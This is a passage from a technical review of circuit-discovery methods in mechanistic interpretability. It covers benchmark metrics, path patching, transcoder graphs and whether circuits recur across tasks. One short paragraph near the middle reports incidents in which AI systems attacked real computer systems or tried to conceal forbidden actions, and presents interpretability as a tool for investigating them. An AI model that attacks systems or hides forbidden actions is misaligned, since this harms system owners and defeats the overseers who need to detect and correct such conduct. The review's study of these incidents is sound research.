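Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upward. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If the circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, the CPR would be 1.5 and the CMD 0.5. A method can get such scores by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers, so it can do well on CPR while misrepresenting the model.

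The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, the score shows how well a method separates the circuit's edges from the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some of the results were:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
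| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Plain EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best across the benchmark. Exact patching was best on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small but poor in Qwen 2.5, and it scored below chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor results are partly because patching is so slow that they used fewer examples. Patching also measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. A method that learned which edges to keep by considering many at once did not do best either.

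The choice of ablation had a large effect. When plain EAP searched for the GPT-2 small circuit, its CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with average activations, and 0.30 with replacement values trained to do as little damage as possible. The final evaluation always used counterfactual activations, which gave an advantage to searches that also used them. The scores show that two circuits are hard to compare unless the studies used the same ablation, but not that counterfactual activations are best for every purpose. Ameisen and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that faithfulness scores can change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

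Later entries improved some results but did not settle which method is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged scores from several methods and raised the CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another discarded edges whose sign was unstable, because the same edge could help on some examples and hurt on others. Its method's CMD was 0.04 or lower for indirect objects in all four models, but 0.45 for one multiple-choice task in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

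*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on the metric. It compares a new method, which accounts for interactions between components, with a rival on 12 combinations of model and task. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. But the new method did better on CMD. Its sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 out of a possible 12, while the rival's was 1.0.

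*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does not need hand-made counterfactuals. It optimises the whole circuit at once, keeping the information needed for the output and discarding the rest. The paper reports smaller and more faithful circuits than recent alternatives on the indirect-object and year-completion tasks.

These scores apply to circuits made of heads, MLP blocks and neurons, not to transcoder graphs. A high score also does not confirm any particular chain, because a circuit can reproduce the model's preference even if it contains a wrong link or leaves out one of two redundant routes. Each important link still needs to be tested by changing A while holding B fixed.

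### Choosing a method

| | Path patching | Gradient screening | Per-layer transcoder graph | Cross-layer transcoder graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Usually heads and MLP blocks | Any component or edge | Features that write to one layer | Features that write to many layers |
| Counterfactual prompt | Needed | Usually needed | Not needed for the graph | Not needed for the graph |
| Cost | About two passes per route after set-up | A few passes for the whole model | Training for every layer, then a backward pass per node traced | As for per-layer, with many more decoder weights to train |
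| Attention | Tests queries, keys and values separately | Includes queries and keys if gradients pass through the softmax | Frozen unless researchers add QK attribution | Frozen unless researchers add QK attribution |
| Typical error | Redundant routes and self-repair hide effects | Saturation and cancellation distort scores | Repeated features make long chains that break easily | Early features skip intermediate steps |

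Path patching is the best choice when researchers can write a good counterfactual and suspect that the answer depends on where heads attend. The indirect-object task met both conditions. Path patching also acts on the original model, so researchers don't have to check whether a replacement model has the same mechanism.

In a large model where the relevant components could be anywhere, gradient screening should come first, with patching reserved for the leading candidates.

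Transcoder graphs are more useful when the computation runs through MLP blocks and researchers don't know which intermediate concepts to look for. If suitable transcoders already exist, making a graph takes little compute. A cross-layer graph is easier to read, but a claim about the number or order of steps needs support from a per-layer graph and from ablations in the original model. Neither kind of graph is a good starting point for studying induction or multiple-choice answering, where the main question is why a head attends to one token rather than another. If the text is unlike the transcoders' training data, it makes sense to check the share of error nodes before interpreting the rest of the graph.

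How complete the chain has to be depends on its purpose, and two leading research groups have lowered their ambitions for completeness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.

Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, announced a similar shift a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Another is a growing need to investigate incidents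 in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigating such an incident requires finding what drove one decision, and a short chain that has passed its tests may be enough for that.

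## Whether the same indirect patterns recur across circuits

Tracing and testing one chain of components takes a lot of work, and the result covers only one behaviour in one model. The result would be more useful if the same chain also explained other behaviours. Researchers who report that a pattern recurs may mean different things, and each needs its own evidence.

### What recurrence can mean

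| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The same component belongs to several circuits | More overlap than chance or unrelated tasks would give |
| The same chain of roles appears, perhaps in different components | Role definitions fixed in advance, and tests of the links between the components |
| The same chain appears in different models | Separate interventions in each model |

If two circuits contain $a$ and $b$ of a model's $n$ components and there is no relation between them, they should share about

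$$\frac{ab}{n}$$

components. Two circuits of 30 heads in a model with 384 heads would share two or three. But this baseline is too low, because some components, such as the first MLP block in GPT-2 small, matter for almost any text. It is fairer to compare a pair of related tasks with pairs of unrelated ones.

Even complete overlap between two circuits' components would not show that a chain recurs. In the toy model, component A affects the logit mainly by sending a signal to component B. In a second task, both components might still matter, but A might affect the logit directly while B responds to something else. The two circuits would contain the same components, but the link from A to B would matter only in the first.

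Comparing models adds a difficulty because head 9.6 in one model doesn't necessarily correspond to head 9.6 in another. Researchers can therefore compare only what the heads do and how they affect each other.

### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task with one that looks quite different. After a solved example, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first repeated the path patching for indirect objects there and found heads with the same roles as in the smaller model.

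On coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Path patching again led back from mover heads, which copy a colour to the output, to duplicate token and induction heads, which detect that the question repeats an object. Between these two groups, three "content gatherer" heads took the place of inhibition heads. They supplied information about what the movers should attend to, whereas inhibition heads supply information about what to avoid. Blocking the content gatherer heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

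The circuits for coloured objects and indirect objects contain 32 distinct heads between them and share 25, or 78%. Unrelated circuits of this size would share about two. Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for completing years and for naming capital cities. By the same measure, these overlap with the coloured-object and indirect-object circuits by only 7% to 10%. As a share of the components in the year and capital-city circuits alone, the overlap is 17% to 25%.

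The three inhibition heads were also active in the coloured objects task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave no useful signal. The researchers forced these heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

| Heads altered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
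| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The response of the mover heads, which the researchers did not alter, is more informative than the higher accuracy, because the changes to the inhibition heads already specified which colours were wrong. The movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads affect the movers in the same way in the indirect-object task, so this experiment tests whether the two tasks share the connection between these heads as well as the heads themselves.

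The connection still works when the input is very different, but the unaltered model gets no benefit from it on the coloured-objects task. The two tasks therefore share the steps that detect a repetition and copy an answer, but differ in the step between them.

### The indirect-object circuit on changed prompts

If the indirect-object circuit works by discarding repeated names, it should fail when both names occur twice, because no name would be left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding a remark that Mary was happy before the part where John gives someone a drink. They also tried a version with another sentence about Mary.

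GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in both cases, though less strongly. The isolated circuit did better than the full model. The researchers traced this to mean ablation, which they had used to isolate the circuit. It removes every path outside the original circuit, including the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads, so those heads could detect only that "John" was repeated. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". An isolated circuit can therefore give the right answers on new prompts for reasons that do not apply to the full model.

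Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found the same heads at each stage and only needed to add connections from the extra mentions of "Mary".

| Prompt | Connections | Share already in the original circuit | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | 100% | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 120 | 92% | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
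| "Mary" three times | 130 | 85% | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

This comparison covers connections as well as heads, but the 92% and 85% figures partly result from its procedure. The researchers started with the original 110 connections and added more, so only additions could lower the overlap. Patching the signals at each repeated name separately gives better evidence. The same heads mattered at the second "John" and the second "Mary" but had opposite effects on the answer, as expected if they suppress whichever name they detect.

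A recurring edge may also function slightly differently on different inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares edges shared by pairs of circuits from the same model. The distribution of these edges' importance over token positions was slightly more similar when the two circuits came from the same kind of input.

### Shared heads in relational reasoning

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, looked for shared circuits in Vicuna-33B, a much larger model with 3,120 heads. Their tasks require the model to relate a fact in the prompt to something learned in training. For example, it should complete "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". In other versions, the model must judge whether a statement is true.

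Tracing eight tasks backward with gradient scores revealed two "True" heads, active when a statement matches the facts in the prompt, and two "False" heads, active when it does not. These heads contribute indirectly. They write at the token that completes the statement, and later components carry the result to the end of the prompt and turn it into "Yes" or "No". On tasks without a yes-or-no answer, the True heads are active on the solved example that comes first, and other heads use their signal to handle the new question in the same way. The heads that retrieve the final answer vary with the relation.

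Ni and colleagues tested these heads by imposing the expected attention pattern on the True heads and disabling the False heads when the correct answer was "Yes", and doing the reverse when it was "No". Average accuracy on three tasks rose by 17%, 14% and 6% in Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. As in the coloured-objects experiment, the intervention required knowing the correct answer, so it shows that the heads can control the output but not that a model would activate them correctly on its own.

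They also trained a simple classifier on the activations of the four heads in Vicuna-33B. It separated true from false statements in two other datasets with 87% and 86% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The signal evidently appears outside the original tasks, though a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. The study reports only the main branches of each circuit and does not compare their overlap with what chance would produce.

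### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether shared components are informative about a particular task. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard sets of the ARC science exam benchmark. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters.

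For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit, $S$, as the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. Reuse within the task is then the average of

$$\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the selection for example $i$. If 17 of the 20 components selected for one example belong to the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 85%. They did all this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and repeated it with individual MLP neurons as the units.

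They measured how specific a circuit is by comparing how much accuracy its task loses when that circuit is removed with how much the task loses, on average, when another task's circuit is removed.

| Units and method | Median reuse within a task | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
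| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from one example to the next. But with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. The results were similar when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

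Addition was a partial exception. The researchers compared circuits in pairs and removed the components that belonged to only one of the two. The components found only in the addition circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks.

### Why unrelated circuits overlap

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in at least one. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while two random selections of a tenth of a model's components would overlap by about 0.05.

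MLP blocks explain much of the difference. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a selection of 10% contains 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85 even if the tasks have nothing in common.

The result for Llama 3.2 3B is stronger evidence of recurrence, because its six task circuits overlap more than their size and make-up can explain. They share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. Each circuit contains between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If the components of each circuit were chosen independently, we would expect about three blocks and almost no heads to appear in all six.

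The three shared heads seem to have general roles. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text, so it may do little on these prompts. Head 15.18 attends to the tokens that matter for the task, such as the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect-object sentences. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start of the text and the body of the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

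Sharing an MLP block is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because each block in this model has 8,192 neurons and two tasks can depend on different ones. In all five models, the neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two ARC sets.

Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results to neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them. Average reuse within a task was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing the top features for each example instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which would make the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name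 differ from example to example. The same chain of roles could therefore recur even if few of the features filling those roles do.

The choice of scoring method also affects which components seem to recur. On the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. One likely reason is that RelP, as Li and Subramani used it, assigns no credit through queries and keys. If two circuits found with one method overlap, it's worth checking whether they still overlap when found with another.

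Merullo and colleagues found much less overlap between unrelated tasks, but the studies do not necessarily conflict. They let the MLP blocks recompute when they traced the circuits for the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks, so no MLP block could appear in either circuit. They also used a stricter threshold for including a head.

Most importantly for indirect contributors, Li and Subramani compare circuits as sets of nodes and include whatever connections the model has between them. Two tasks could use the same 17 components but depend on different connections, or carry out the same chain with different neurons. To test whether a link recurs, researchers could path patch the same connection in both tasks, measure how the receiver responds, and compare the results with those for random connections between components of the same types.

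### Across model sizes and during training

Induction heads are the best-known example of a recurring role. They appear in models with only two attention layers and in much larger ones, and they contribute to circuits for different tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 contribute to the indirect-object, coloured-objects and year-completion tasks. Merullo and colleagues confirmed the roles of induction heads by running the model on random repeated tokens, so the label does not depend on the tasks they were comparing. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that calling a head an induction head can leave out much of what it does.

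Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the indirect-object task with the ten most important for the coloured-objects task in larger versions of GPT-2. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of GPT-2 XL's top heads for indirect objects copied what they attended to on both tasks, and one suppressed it on both. A larger model may have more heads capable of each role, so comparing individual heads could understate how much its circuits have in common. The researchers patched only the direct paths to the logits, so the comparison doesn't cover the heads that influence the mover heads.

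Similarly, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that different heads could take over a role during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. They followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The name suppression that Chen and colleagues found with UNPACK varied in strength across the five Pythia models. The table shows the credit that each mention of the wrong name received for that name's logit, as a percentage of all positive credit. A negative number means that the mention lowers that logit.

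| Pythia model | First mention | Second mention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 26.2 | 1.5 | 24.7 |
| 410M | 48.8 | −18.1 | 66.9 |
| 1.4B | 41.3 | −39.6 | 80.9 |
| 2.8B | 35.1 | 3.4 | 31.7 |
| 6.9B | 33.9 | −29.3 | 63.2 |

In control prompts without a repeated name, the name at the later position received between 14.7 and 32.5 for its own logit. The repetition therefore changes the result at every model size, though less clearly at 2.8 billion parameters. This supports the idea that all five models suppress repeated names, but it does not show that they use the same chain, because the comparison covers tokens rather than heads and involves no interventions.

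Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model. They used a stricter definition here, counting a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in 95% of examples. Reuse peaked at between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, then declined. This is compatible with the result from Tigges and colleagues, because reuse measures how similar the examples are at one checkpoint, while their result concerns whether an algorithm persists between checkpoints. The model also performed near chance on most of the tasks for much of its training, so some of these circuits are for tasks it could not yet do.

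### Recurring patterns in attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so finding a recurring pattern means matching nodes between graphs. Token positions differ from one phrasing to another, so *Circuit-Diff* (2026) matches features instead. For each phrasing of a fact, the method adds up a feature's scores over all positions and divides by that prompt's median. It then combines the results from $m$ phrasings:

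$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\Phi_i(p)$ is the score of feature $i$ on phrasing $p$. Setting $\rho$ to ½ favours features that recur, while setting it to 2 favours features that respond strongly to any one phrasing. A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings gets 1 with either setting. A feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three gets 0.25 when $\rho$ is ½ and 2 when $\rho$ is 2. The method discards features that change in opposite directions on different phrasings.

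*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also describes the repeated features that per-layer transcoders learn. These features can make graphs harder to match, because two graphs that contain different versions of the same feature will look less alike than they are.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) compares roles instead of individual features. The program checks where each feature in a graph is active on a few related prompts, then assigns it one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relation, or promoting an upcoming word. It groups features with the same role and name.

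They tested the groups in Gemma 2 2B on four kinds of two-step question, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For each pair of questions, they suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for the other. They compared the effect with that of random features from the same layers.

| Type of question | Target answer appeared, labelled features | Target answer appeared, random features |
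|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures use the best combination of groups for each pair, after a search over different strengths. The random features went through the same search, so it cannot explain the gap. The grouping therefore finds features that matter in all four domains, though it works much worse for painters.

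The results are weaker evidence that the same chain recurs. Birardi and Paulo chose the four roles to cover most of the features they had seen, so finding those roles in every domain is expected. The swaps measure the effect on the answer, but not whether the features for a city act through those for its state. Testing that would require changing the city features while holding the state features fixed, then doing the same with the corresponding groups in the other domains.

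Counting recurring edges would not show whether the same indirect patterns recur either. The weight between two transcoder features at the same token is fixed, so when both features are active together again, the edge between them generally recurs too. That edge may affect the answer to one prompt but not another. Edges through attention are more informative because the relevant head must also attend to the right token. Researchers could measure how often an edge has a detectable effect and compare that rate with the rate for other pairs of features that are active equally often.

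### Whether overlap reflects general-purpose machinery

Li and Subramani acknowledge that their results may have a more positive interpretation. Circuits for different tasks need not be distinct if training leads models to develop operations that many tasks can use. Such reuse might help models generalise. For example, a model could learn from examples in a prompt by retrieving and combining information in the same way for each new task. The shared components would then be worth studying in their own right.

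Removing a useful general operation can look the same as removing something every computation happens to need, because both damage many tasks. A better test is to change the component's input or output and predict the specific result in each task. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads passes this test in GPT-2 Medium, where redirecting the inhibition heads made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours. Nobody has reported a comparable test for the 14 MLP blocks shared by the tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks may store knowledge or convert tokens into a useful form, but they leave the analysis to future work.

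The distinction matters less to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Editing a shared block's weights to correct one task could affect other tasks, whether the block performs one general operation or many unrelated ones.
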